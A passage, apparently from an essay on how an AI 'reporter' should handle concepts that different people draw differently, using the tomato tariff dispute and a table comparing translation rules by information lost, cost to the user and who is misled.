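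Still, it can be worthwhile to move the choice to a legislature or a court, which can hear from both sides, consider what the tariff is for and publish its decision so that importers know how their goods will be classified. It can also give a word a new meaning for a particular purpose, which no reporter should do on its own. Congress could have ended the dispute by adding "tomatoes" to either list.

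The rules compare as follows, assuming that the reporter translates each concept correctly.

| Rule | Information lost | Cost to the user | Who can be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker's own concepts | Distinctions that only other people draw | Labelling enough cases to teach the reporter her concepts | People who hear the answer second-hand |
| Deference to experts | Everyday distinctions and those of rival experts | Learning what the experts mean | Anyone who didn't intend to defer to them |
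| Majority's concepts | The minority's distinctions | Little for one question, but answers to linked questions may conflict | The minority, often without noticing |
| Common coarsening | Almost everything when categories cut across one another | Asking again in narrower terms | Anyone who takes a vague answer to mean that the facts are unknown |
| Unanimous answers only | The answer in every disputed case | Working out disputed cases herself | Anyone who mistakes a dispute about a word for doubt about the facts |
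| Separate, marked answers | Only distinctions from concepts left off the list | Reading several answers and knowing which applies | Anyone who picks the wrong label or whose concept is missing |
| Delegation | Whatever the delegate's own rule discards | Choosing a delegate and waiting for a decision | Anyone who doesn't know which meaning the delegate chose |
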